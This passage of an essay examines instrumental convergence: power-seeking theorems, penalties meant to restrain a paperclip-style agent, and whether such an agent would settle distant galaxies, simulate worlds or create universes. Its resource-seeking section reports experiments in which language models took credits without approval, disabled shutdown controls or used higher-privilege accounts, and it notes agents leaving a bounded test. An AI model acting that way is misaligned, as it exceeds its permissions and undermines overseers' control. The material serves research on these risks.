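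The designers could instead use a baseline of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent then has no reason to freeze the world, but it may try to cancel out the good effects of its own work. After curing a patient, for example, it might arrange for the patient to die when they would have died without the cure. The designers also have to choose λ. If it is too low, it won't restrain the agent, and if it is too high, the agent won't even make the paperclips.

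A penalty for using resources is simpler, and it worked well in the example of the recount. But the designers have to decide whose steel use the penalty covers. If it covers only the steel the agent uses itself, the agent can build a second machine without the penalty and let that machine do the counting. If it covers all the steel anyone uses, the agent has a motive to stop people from using steel. Covering all the steel used because of the agent's actions would deal with both problems, but someone would then have to work out what would have happened without the agent, as with an impact penalty.

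A price on resources also can't limit every agent's expansion. If utility is linear in paperclips and each ton of steel is worth more to the agent than it costs, the agent will keep acquiring steel.

These remedies would probably work better together. An agent with a quota, a deadline and a penalty for using resources would have little reason to expand, even if one of the three were badly designed. The designers would still need to train an AI to have such a goal, and they couldn't test how it would act if it could reach a galaxy's resources.

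### Counting the goals that favour power

A few examples can't show what most goals would lead to, so several researchers have tried to prove more general results. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems apply to agents that already have a use for more resources. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2021) instead compares which actions would best serve different goals in the same situation.

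Their agent moves among a finite number of states and gets a reward in each one. They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to collect future rewards from there. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives their definition as

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V*(*s*) is the total reward the agent would collect by acting as well as possible from *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is an average over the goals the agent might have.

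Turner and colleagues work out what an agent would prefer under "most" goals by swapping a goal's rewards among the states. Suppose an agent has to spend the rest of time in one of three states. In one it is shut down, and the other two are in a room it can enter. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways, and in four of them the highest reward is in the room. If the room had 99 states, the agent would prefer it to being shut down in 99% of the assignments.

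Turner and colleagues prove two general results. If the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, perhaps with different labels, then at least as many swaps make the first state more powerful than the second as make it less powerful. Under further conditions, the same holds for which action is best, so keeping options open tends to be the better choice. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents who care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

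Thorstad tests the argument with a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of states that the agent can move among but never leave, in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. If that implication is right, designers have an easy way to make an AI harmless. If it is wrong because a clever agent would see that all these states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict how the agent would respond to shutdown.

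A defender could reply that an agent with a goal in the outside world has no use for Dreamland, however many states it contains. This is a good reason to expect such an agent to avoid shutdown, but it relies on knowing what the agent wants. Turner and colleagues had hoped to draw conclusions without knowing that.

The agent that wants its cathedral to stand also gives all possible states of other galaxies the same value, unless they affect the cathedral. Simply counting states would therefore overstate its reason to send probes, because every reachable galaxy adds an enormous number of them.

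Thorstad also doubts that swapping rewards reveals much about real agents. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives to these outcomes, he would prefer to rob her, but this doesn't mean that he nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder as options produces many more swaps that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. In his earlier paper, Thorstad also complains that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design an AI. The theorems may show that designers have to use some judgment, but not that they will fail.

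### What random goals would lead to

Gallow is willing to assume that Sia's desires are random when considering what it would choose. This means that our probabilities for how much Sia wants each possible world have the same average and are symmetric around that average, and that learning how much Sia wants one world gives us no information about how much it wants another.

For any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them yields a great deal of power. With three or more options, some acts can be more likely to be chosen than others. The expected utility of an act that might lead to many different worlds is an average of many random numbers, so it is usually middling. An act that leads to one world for certain is more likely to be either the best option or the worst. The resulting bias can fall far short of a guarantee. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia's chances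 of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Gallow finds two other biases, one towards preserving one's desires and one towards acts that allow more choices later. But random desires don't produce a general bias towards survival, better technology or more resources. Becoming more intelligent might leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what it would choose afterwards. Sending probes to unknown galaxies seems to have the same drawback.

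The independence assumption is hard to accept, though. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably also like one with a million and one. Real goals tend to value similar worlds similarly, and resources may be useful for many of those goals even if they aren't useful for random ones. Gallow's result supports the view that we need to know something about an agent's goals more than it supports the view that real AIs won't seek resources.

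Tarsney finds more support for convergence from a similar starting point. He considers an agent that knows how likely each choice is to lead to each final outcome, and whose utilities are random. One position is more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. His first four propositions cover different ways to make this definition precise.

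| How the stronger position compares with the weaker one | What an agent with random utilities does |
|---|---|
| It allows everything the weaker one allows, and more | It is more likely to choose the stronger position, but not certain to |
| It extends what the weaker one allows in every direction | It is almost certain to choose the stronger position |
| It allows as much as the weaker one and more, but for different outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose the stronger position |
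| It extends what the weaker one allows in every direction, but for different outcomes | It is more likely to choose the stronger position, but not certain to |

Money or energy could extend an agent's options in every direction if it helped with every goal the agent might have. Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation that real choices rarely fit, since most actions close off some options while opening others.

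His fifth proposition is that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each.

Which position an agent would choose depends on how many of the possible outcomes it likes. An agent that likes every outcome except one would choose the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of about 0.92. An agent that likes only one outcome would choose the second, where it has a 25% chance of getting that outcome instead of about 11%.

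If an agent wants only a million paperclips and already has them in a warehouse, most futures fully satisfy its goal. It wants power mainly to prevent the few futures in which it loses the paperclips, so a strong lock may be much more useful to it than an army.

Tarsney thinks convergence is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected utility maximisers would want such power unless their prospects were already very good or getting it required very large sacrifices or risks. Both exceptions could apply to an easily satisfied agent, which makes its behaviour harder to predict. An agent with many powerful competitors might not think power worth the risk, though a superintelligence with no serious rivals might gain it easily.

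### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

Thorstad's 2026 paper distinguishes between agents that would pursue some power and agents that would pursue it to a catastrophic degree, meaning one that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and fewer still want to rule the world. A theorem showing that an agent would like more power, or would take some, doesn't show that it would take enough to cause a catastrophe.

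We could similarly distinguish between wanting some resources from space and wanting everything within reach. The agent with the warehouse might mine an asteroid for extra steel without trying to occupy the galaxy. Unlimited expansion is also different from catastrophe for humanity. The agent with a Friday deadline might wreck the world's economy without sending anything to another star, while an agent guarding a cathedral might place small telescopes around a million stars and leave everyone alone.

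Thorstad's comparison with a bank robber depends on people having more than one goal. He would find the stolen money useful, but he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. These values stop him from stealing long before he runs out of uses for money. An agent that cares only about having exactly a million paperclips has no other values to stop it from taking more resources. The comparison is therefore reassuring about AIs with many values, at least if some of those values protect people, but not about the single-minded agents in Bostrom's examples.

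Defenders of the argument expect some AIs to have dangerously incomplete values. Trainers may reward the wrong thing, or an AI may learn a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can test millions of treatments at once.

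Thorstad replies that such mistakes come from very simple systems or from instructions that leave out almost everything people care about. He gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone. It refused and gave reducing suffering as its aim. This is some evidence that language models can fill in what an instruction leaves out, but only weak evidence about what a model would do with real power.

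Some AIs might dislike seeking power in itself. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it. He also thinks that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be worrying enough. This is a fair reply to anyone reassured that there is only a bias toward seeking power, but it doesn't establish whether the chance is anywhere near 50%.

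Even an agent that wanted a lot of power might not take it from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested. Each of them has complete power over the toppings without depriving the others of it. Agents compete for power, at least in part, when they want different things and won't give way. An AI that expanded into empty galaxies would take little from people today, but it could take resources that they or their descendants would want later.

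### Resource-seeking in current language models

Experiments provide some evidence about how existing language models behave when taking extra resources would be useful. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one task, a team was about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The model could reduce the team's usage and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts included disabling a shutdown control and running a job on an account with higher privileges.

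Each task had eight versions, and every model attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

Whether models used the shortcut depended most on whether they needed it to finish. When the rules prohibited the shortcut and the official procedure was available, models used the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, this rose to 37 of 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut but it no longer helped with the task, models used it 7.6 percentage points less often than when it was both allowed and useful.

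We would expect this pattern if the models sought resources for the task. In one run, GLM-5.1 still needed 500 credits after making all the savings it safely could, and it took exactly 500 from another team. This broke the rules, but the model didn't take extra as a reserve in case it had miscounted. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Small changes to the task made the models much less likely to take the shortcut. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues again blocked the official procedure, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report the problem. The tasks were short and the stakes were low, so the results don't show whether a much more capable agent with a long-term goal would be as easy to restrain.

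In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied how this kind of behaviour changes during training. They tested 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model, on 76 questions about behaviours such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts.

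After the model learned to imitate example answers, the judge found such reasoning in 25.0% of its responses. The figure rose to 38.2% after training on preferred answers. Its trainers then rewarded it for solving problems whose answers a computer could check, such as mathematics problems. The figure reached 46.1% early in this stage but fell to 11.8% by the end. More training towards a measurable objective therefore didn't steadily increase the behaviour, at least in this model.

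The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall decline. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% when the percentage was highest. The test also measured only what the model wrote about power, so it doesn't show whether the model would take any.

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that agents had left a bounded test and acted on outside systems. So a limited task may not keep an agent's actions within limits. But this behaviour doesn't reveal the agents' final goals, since an agent that wanted only to do well on the test could have acted the same way.

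## Distant galaxies: what can be reached and what can be brought back

Even an agent that always wanted more galaxies could reach only a limited number, because the accelerating expansion of space puts most of them out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within this limit, fewer than 5% of those we can observe.

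The furthest galaxy from which anything could return is about 8.25 billion light years away, half the distance to the furthest galaxy a probe could reach. A probe can travel beyond this return limit, but then neither it nor any signal it sends from there can ever get home. Because volume depends on the cube of distance, the region within the return limit has an eighth of the volume of the reachable region, and Ord estimates that it contains about 2 billion galaxies.

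Both limits are shrinking. About three galaxies a year pass beyond the one-way limit. In roughly 150 billion years, an agent in the Milky Way will be able to reach only the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with ours.

These figures depend on dark energy, the unknown form of energy that makes the expansion speed up. Ord assumes that its density stays constant, which is consistent with the measurements he cites. If dark energy thins out slowly, the figures are roughly the same. If the acceleration ever stopped for good, no galaxy would be permanently out of reach.

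### How self-copying probes would spread

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate the energy needed to settle every galaxy within reach. They wanted to show that the absence of visible aliens is more puzzling than people had thought, because aliens could have come from millions of other galaxies as well as our own.

The plan begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun. Factories there turn it into mirrors, which collect more sunlight and beam power back to the mines. The added power speeds up mining, so growth is exponential. Even if it takes five years to turn each batch of rock into working mirrors, the machines use up the whole planet in about 31 years.

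The mirrors then power electromagnetic guns that fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from the material it finds. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a replicator weighs 30 grams, partly because an acorn weighs about a gram and can build an oak tree. On arrival, the probe slows down with a rocket and lands on an asteroid or planet. The replicator builds a new set of mirrors and launches probes at the stars in its galaxy. Nearly every reachable star is only two or three generations of copies away from the Sun.

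| Launch speed | Rocket for slowing down | Furthest distance reached | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The distances are shorter than Ord's method would give because these probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows them. A probe that kept up half the speed of light, for example by stopping along the way to relaunch, would get about twice as far. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies, so they find fewer within a given distance than Ord does.

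In the fusion case, the mirrors need about 30 millionths of a second to collect enough energy for one galaxy. An agent that could use even a tiny fraction of that galaxy's matter would gain far more than the energy it used.

The estimates are less secure than their precision suggests. If the replicator weighed 500 tons instead of 30 grams, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years of sunlight, which is still very little time on a cosmic scale. Dust could be a bigger problem, because a probe travelling at 99% of light speed might not survive hitting a speck weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram. The number of probes that have to leave for one to arrive is about

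R = e^(*d*A*ρ*)

where *d* is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and *ρ* is the density of dangerous specks. For the longest journeys, Armstrong and Sandberg get about 31, so they send 40 probes to each galaxy. But *ρ* is in the exponent. With ten times as many specks, R would be more than 700 trillion. They name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest parts of the plan.

### Using a galaxy or bringing it home

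An agent that values paperclips wherever they are can turn a distant galaxy's iron into paperclips there. A home-bound agent, which values only paperclips near the Sun, benefits from an expedition only if it brings back more resources than it uses, before the expansion of space makes returning them impossible.

Suppose probes travel outwards at a steady fraction *f* of the speed of light, and whatever they send back travels at a fraction *g*. Light that sets out now can cover 16.5 billion light years in the whole of future time, and anything slower covers a proportional share. A one-way probe can use all of this for the outward journey, so its reach is 16.5 × *f*. For a galaxy at distance *d*, a round trip has to satisfy

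*d*/*f* + *d*/*g* ≤ 16.5

which gives a reach of 16.5 × *fg*/(*f* + *g*). The one-way reach is therefore longer by a factor of 1 + *f*/*g*, and the one-way volume is larger by the cube of that factor.

| Speed out | Speed back | One-way reach (billion light years) | Return reach (billion light years) | How many times larger the one-way volume is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost light speed | Light speed (signals) | 16.5 | 8.25 | 8 |
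| 50% | Light speed (signals) | 8.25 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 10% (matter) | 1.65 | 0.83 | 8 |
| Almost light speed | 10% (matter) | 16.5 | 1.5 | About 1,300 |

If both agents have fast probes but can move heavy cargo only slowly, the agent that counts all paperclips can use more than a thousand times as much space as the home-bound agent. The practical gap is even larger, because a shipment from close to the return limit would take almost forever to arrive. Energy sent home as light would also lose most of its value, because the expansion of space stretches light and reduces its energy.

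The home-bound agent might do better to bring back information, by using computers in distant galaxies to work out, say, the best design for a paperclip factory and send home the answer. Ord doubts this would add much. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is getting colder. The distant computers would have to send their answers before they lost contact, while space was still relatively warm. An agent that stayed at home and waited 500 billion years might do as much computing with one galaxy as with a billion galaxies whose results had to be sent early. This assumes that someone can build computers that work at such low temperatures, which may be impossible.

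### Moving stars before they are lost

The most detailed plan for bringing resources home involves moving whole stars. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018) considers a civilisation that wants as much usable energy as possible in one place. Its probes travel outwards, surround each star they reach with collectors, and use the star's own light to push it towards home. Once the star is close enough, gravity stops the expansion of the universe from carrying it away.

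If all the light a star gives off in time *t* goes into its motion, its speed is

*v* = √(2L*t*/M)

where L is its brightness (energy given off per unit of time) and M is its mass. After a billion years, a star like the Sun would be moving at about 1.2% of the speed of light. A star with a fifth of the Sun's mass is so faint that it would reach only about 0.2%. Heavier stars accelerate faster but burn out sooner. A star twice as massive as the Sun lasts less than two billion years, so it would often be dead on arrival. The best targets are therefore stars between about a fifth of the Sun's mass and the Sun's own mass.

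Hooper finds that a civilisation that moved its probes and stars at no more than 10% of light speed could collect stars from up to about 160 million light years away, and a few from slightly over 200 million. With a 1% limit, the range would be about 65 million light years. With the 10% limit, the stars bound to the Local Group 30 billion years from now would together give off several thousand times as much light as they would if none had been collected.

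This is a huge gain for a home-bound agent, but one-way probes could use a much larger region. At a steady 10% of light speed, they could reach 1.65 billion light years, about ten times Hooper's main range and so about a thousand times the volume. The round-trip formula gives a range of 830 million light years at that speed. Hooper's range is much shorter because stars take so long to accelerate.

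Hooper's figures are also optimistic because they assume that nearly all of a star's light goes into moving it, and he doesn't explain how a civilisation would do this. Reflecting the light in one direction would give a Sun-like star less than a hundredth of the speed in his figures over the first billion years. To do better, the civilisation would have to throw some of the star's matter backwards as propellant. The light used to move the star would also be unavailable when it arrived, and a billion years of pushing would use about a tenth of all the light a Sun-like star emits in its lifetime. An agent that could make its paperclips beside the star would avoid these losses.

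### Rivals and defence

A home-bound agent might occupy galaxies to stop others from using them against it, even if mining them could never bring home more resources than it used. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even civilisations with no use for the universe could reason this way. Each might be happy to leave the galaxies empty, but would worry that another would take them and become dangerous. Since launching probes uses so little energy, each would try to get there first. The probes could then wait quietly as a police force, and could also stop groups from the agent's own civilisation from escaping to build up power elsewhere.

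Expanding early would probably help. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2014) models civilisations that spread like bubbles in a boiling liquid, to study first-mover advantage and competition between strategies. Armstrong and Sandberg also expect earlier civilisations to be able to claim a much larger share of the universe than later ones.

Even if a home-bound agent feared every possible rival, it would gain nothing by defending galaxies beyond the return limit of 8.25 billion light years. Suppose it sends a probe at almost light speed to a galaxy 10 billion light years away. By the time the probe arrives, the galaxy will be too far away for anything leaving it to reach the Sun, so guarding it would not protect the paperclips at home. An enemy that left the galaxy earlier might still be on its way, but the agent could stop it only by meeting it closer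 to home. The agent that counts all paperclips does have a reason to defend galaxies beyond the return limit, because it values the paperclips there.

An agent might instead wait until it saw a rival coming, but the warning could be short. Ord points out that a civilisation expanding at half the speed of light has already covered half the distance to us when we first see it. If we ignore the expansion of space, a civilisation that started a billion light years away would give us a billion years of warning at half the speed of light, but only about ten million years at 99%.

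A distant telescope would not help much in detecting a rival that was easy to see, because the rival's light would reach home at least as soon as any message from the telescope. It could help detect a rival that was too faint to see from home or was trying to hide. Ord describes how an expanding civilisation could delay visible activity in each galaxy until the light could no longer escape the region the civilisation would eventually settle. Others could then detect it only from inside that region. This is a reason to put a small observation post in many galaxies, but not to use up their stars.

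### Losing control of distant copies

The argument for taking galaxies first assumes that an agent can trust its own probes. Sending an order to a copy of itself even in the nearby Andromeda galaxy and getting a reply would take about five million years. Copies beyond the return limit could never report back.

Ord warns that a civilisation's values might drift so far over billions of years that its original aims would fail. A conversation on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, raises the similar concern that our descendants will eventually be too spread out to coordinate, so we might want to settle beforehand what should be true for all of them.

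Armstrong and Sandberg are more hopeful about keeping control. They discuss an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that colonists who move from star to star in short hops will evolve towards spreading as fast as possible and using up whatever they find. If probes instead go straight to their destinations, such changes can build up over at most a few generations of copying. This is a good reply to worries about copying, but each copy would also have to keep its goal for billions of years after it arrived.

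Suppose an agent sends one copy to each of the 2 billion galaxies within the return limit, and each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning against it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one copy turns against the agent is about 86%. If all the copies share a design flaw, they might turn against it together.

The agent that counts all paperclips could accept a few failures, because it would usually lose only a small part of its gains to each one. A home-bound agent has much less to gain from each copy, and a single hostile copy could come back and destroy everything it values. It therefore has to weigh the danger from outside rivals against the danger of creating its own. If it saw no sign of other civilisations, it might be safer with a few simple outposts than with 2 billion intelligent copies of itself.

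### What a delay costs

An agent could reduce this danger by testing its probes for longer before launching them. Ord calculates that by waiting a year, it would lose about one part in five billion of the galaxies it could otherwise reach. It would lose about 0.02% by waiting a million years and about 20% by waiting a billion years. If an agent's utility is linear in the number of galaxies it obtains, it should wait another year whenever the extra testing would raise the probability of success by more than one part in five billion.

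Delay also wastes starlight. In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many human lives this energy could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed that the supercluster has about 10¹³ stars and that each could power 10⁴² computer operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the stars could support 10³⁸ minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. Even if each star supported only ten billion biological people, every second of delay would mean more than 10¹³ fewer lives.

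Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of never settling space matters more than settling it soon. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes only a small fraction of the total. He calculated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

How much an agent loses with each second of delay also depends on what it can use. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. An agent that could get energy in other ways, such as by dropping matter into black holes, might lose little from the light that escaped before it arrived. A paperclip maximiser that was short of iron, not energy, would lose little when a star burned hydrogen, because that destroys no iron.

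Bostrom's estimate matters most to an agent whose utility is linear in the total value across all places and times. He allows that someone who gives later lives somewhat less weight, or cares partly about variety, could still consider the loss enormous. But someone who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway would not count the missing 10²⁹ lives as a loss, and would care about settling space to the extent that it made the lives of people in that group longer or better.

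A home-bound agent loses nothing when a galaxy passes the one-way limit of 16.5 billion light years, because it could never have brought anything back from there. Galaxies also pass the return limit, at a rate of about two every five years. Losing these galaxies matters to the agent only if it could have brought something back from them and still had a use for it at home.

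## Simulated worlds and newly created universes

An agent that wanted more room than the reachable galaxies offer might simulate a world on its computers or, if some speculative physics is right, start a new universe in a laboratory. It would control everything in the simulated world but gain no matter from it. A laboratory universe might contain as much matter as all the galaxies we can see, but the agent could never use any of it.

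### Worlds on the agent's own computers

A simulated galaxy can contain a hundred billion stars, but their light can't power anything outside the simulation. The agent supplies all the hardware and energy for the simulation, so running it never gives the agent more of either. Running another simulation inside the first one doesn't help, because both use the same hardware.

The agent can still get information from a simulation. Suppose it has a million tons of steel and its factories waste some of that. If a simulation that uses up 1,000 tons would show the agent how to waste one percentage point less, it would save about 10,000 tons, so the simulation is worth running. Agents with many different goals would have similar reasons to simulate factories, rivals or star systems. But they would want no more detail than they needed, and they could switch the simulation off once they had the answer.

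An agent that valued the contents of a simulation would want to keep it running. Whether a simulated paperclip counts as a paperclip depends on how the agent's goal is defined. If the goal is about physical objects, it doesn't count, because all that physically exists is a pattern of charges in a memory chip. If the designers defined a paperclip as anything that holds sheets of paper together, there is a stronger case for counting a simulated paperclip that holds simulated paper.

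Whether the agent values simulated paperclips could change almost everything it builds. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a paperclip, and a gram of memory holds 10¹⁵ bits. The agent could then use a gram of matter to make one steel paperclip or store a trillion simulated ones. If it valued both kinds equally, it would build almost nothing but memory. It would also need a rule for how detailed a simulated paperclip has to be. Without one, it could store the number 10¹⁰⁰, which takes only 333 bits, and treat this as a simulation of 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips.

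Simulations are better suited to goals about patterns or experiences. Stored melodies would satisfy an agent that wanted as many different melodies as possible to exist. If a mind is a kind of computation, a simulated person could be as happy as a biological one. Bostrom estimates that a star could power 10²⁵ simulated minds or support ten billion biological people.

Nobody knows whether simulated minds would have experiences. But an agent whose utility is linear in happy lives would choose the simulations as long as it thought the chance that they would was above 10¹⁰/10²⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. It might therefore fill galaxies with computers while almost certain that nobody in them felt anything. An agent with bounded utility could reasonably keep some biological people as well.

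A simulation is physically in our universe, and the agent can inspect it at any time. An agent that counts only paperclips in this universe, or only those it can check, could therefore exclude simulated paperclips for being simulated, but not for their location. Paperclips in a universe created in a laboratory could be real steel, but many goals would exclude them because of where they are.

### A recipe for a universe

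The idea of making a universe comes from the theory of cosmic inflation. Alan Guth, who helped develop the theory, describes a method in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling* that needs only a tiny region of false vacuum. This is a state in which space holds a huge amount of energy because a field is stuck above its lowest energy.

An ordinary gas thins out as it expands, but the density of false vacuum, ρ, stays the same. If someone pulled out the piston of a chamber full of it, the chamber would hold more energy than before, and that energy would have to come from the person pulling. False vacuum therefore resists being stretched, which means that it has negative pressure:

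p = −ρc²

In general relativity, gravity slows the expansion of space at a rate proportional to ρ + 3p/c². For false vacuum this is ρ − 3ρ = −2ρ, which is negative, so the expansion speeds up. The growing region doesn't need more energy from outside, because the negative energy of gravity balances the energy of its contents.

Guth bases his figures on an energy of about 10¹⁴ GeV, at which some theories unite three of the forces of nature. The region would have to be about 10⁻²⁴ cm across, roughly a hundred-billionth of the width of a proton, and have a mass of about 10 kg. Nobody has any prospect of compressing matter that much.

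Someone watching from the laboratory would not expect the bubble containing a new universe to grow and swallow the laboratory, because the pressure is higher outside the bubble than inside. The bubble can still expand, because it makes new space instead of taking up existing space. It is like a blister joined to a flat rubber sheet by a narrow neck. The blister swells, the neck closes, and the blister comes away. In *How to create a universe*, Gordon McCabe compares this to a raindrop that hangs from a gable, stretches and falls.

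From the laboratory, the neck looks like a small black hole. Once the new universe starts to inflate, nothing can travel between it and the laboratory in either direction. According to the standard theory of black holes, a 10 kg hole would evaporate in less than a trillionth of a second, releasing as much energy as about 200 million tons of TNT, which might destroy the laboratory.

### The obstacle and the way around it

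A bubble of false vacuum that starts small and weighs less than a critical mass, about 10 kg in Guth's example, reaches a maximum size and then collapses. A heavier one can grow forever. But Farhi and Guth (1987) proved in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* that any spherical bubble that grows past a critical size must have come from an initial singularity, a point where density becomes infinite and known physics breaks down. The Big Bang may have begun with one, but none seem to be available now.

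The proof applies a theorem by Roger Penrose with time reversed. He showed that matter collapsing fast enough must end in a singularity, so a region expanding fast enough must have begun in one. Inside a large bubble of false vacuum, space expands so fast that even light aimed inwards from the surface of a sphere spreads apart. The theorem also assumes that the surrounding space is open and that energy is never negative along a ray of light. Farhi and Guth couldn't rule out an exception for irregularly shaped bubbles, and quantum theory allows violations of that energy assumption.

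Farhi, Guth and Guven (1990), in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory*, suggested a way around the problem. An agent could make a bubble below the critical mass, which doesn't need a singularity. In classical physics, this bubble would collapse. But quantum particles sometimes get through barriers they don't have the energy to climb, which is called tunnelling. The bubble might similarly tunnel into a larger one of the same mass, which would then grow into a universe.

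Farhi and his colleagues tried to calculate the chance of this in two ways. They found flaws in one calculation, and the other produced a shape that isn't a proper space, so they could only conjecture that their answer was right. Another group then got the same answer by a somewhat different method.

The answer isn't encouraging. Guth's rough estimate of the chance is

P ≈ e^(−1/(Gχ²))

where G is the strength of gravity and χ is the bubble's rate of expansion, in units that make the speed of light and Planck's constant equal to 1. At 10¹⁴ GeV the exponent is about −10¹⁹, unless the bubble's mass is extremely close to the critical value. Even 10¹⁰⁰ attempts would almost certainly fail. But the size of the exponent falls with the fourth power of the energy, so tunnelling might become reasonably likely near the Planck scale, about 10¹⁹ GeV, where quantum effects on gravity become strong.

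Linde (1991), in *Hard Art of the Universe Creation*, estimated the chance that random fluctuations in very hot matter would start a universe directly. In one simple theory, the chance is at most about e^(−10/λ^(3/4)), where λ measures how strongly a field interacts with itself. This limit is about one in 20,000 if λ is 1, but about e^(−10 billion) if λ is 10⁻¹², a value Guth gives for the field that drove inflation. Even the one-in-20,000 chance requires temperatures near the Planck scale. Linde also left an unknown constant in the exponent and warned that his estimates couldn't replace a full calculation.

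### What physicists think now

Some later work examines whether the first small bubble could last long enough to tunnel. *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?* (Sakai et al., 2006) points out that the bubble would collapse almost as soon as it formed, and suggests starting instead with a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only a north or a south pole. If an experimenter added enough mass to a stable monopole, it might inflate without tunnelling and without a singularity in the experimenter's past. Nobody has found a monopole, and making one would take far more energy than present accelerators can provide.

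The calculations also assume a perfectly round bubble. In *Dynamics and instability of false vacuum bubbles*, Aguirre and Johnson argue that it is unclear whether tunnelling can happen at all with bubbles of other shapes. Another oddity, which Aguirre notes in *Eternal Inflation, past and future* (2007), is that the original space seems to play no part in creating the new universe as the mass of the starting bubble shrinks to zero.

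A more basic objection comes from Susskind (2021), in *Three Impossible Theories*. Imagine that the process swallows someone called Alice, who wakes up inside the new universe. The observable region around her used to have an entropy, or disorder, of about 10¹²⁰, and her new one has much less. The second law of thermodynamics allows a fall from S_A to S_B only with a probability of about

P ≈ e^(−(S_A − S_B))

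This is vastly smaller than the chance Farhi and his colleagues calculated, which doesn't depend on S_A. The objection relies on a conjecture that the second law holds for everything an observer can see in an expanding universe. Susskind admits that the conjecture has much less support than the similar principle for black holes, and that it may be less certain for someone who falls into one.

In *Quantum Transitions, Detailed Balance, Black Holes and Nothingness* (2023), Céspedes, de Alwis and colleagues reply with a calculation that allows tunnelling from flat space into an inflating universe. In their results, forward and backward transitions balance as thermodynamics requires when the black hole is small, but not when it is larger. Céspedes and colleagues say they don't know how to interpret this.

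The theory is still changing. Coudarchet, Freivogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Lorentzian Geometry of Tunneling in Global de Sitter at Late Time* that the usual picture of tunnelling between expanding universes can't generally describe a small bubble forming inside a large, old universe. They worked out a different picture and were surprised that it gave the usual tunnelling rate. They list creation behind a black hole's horizon as one of several approaches to such transitions.

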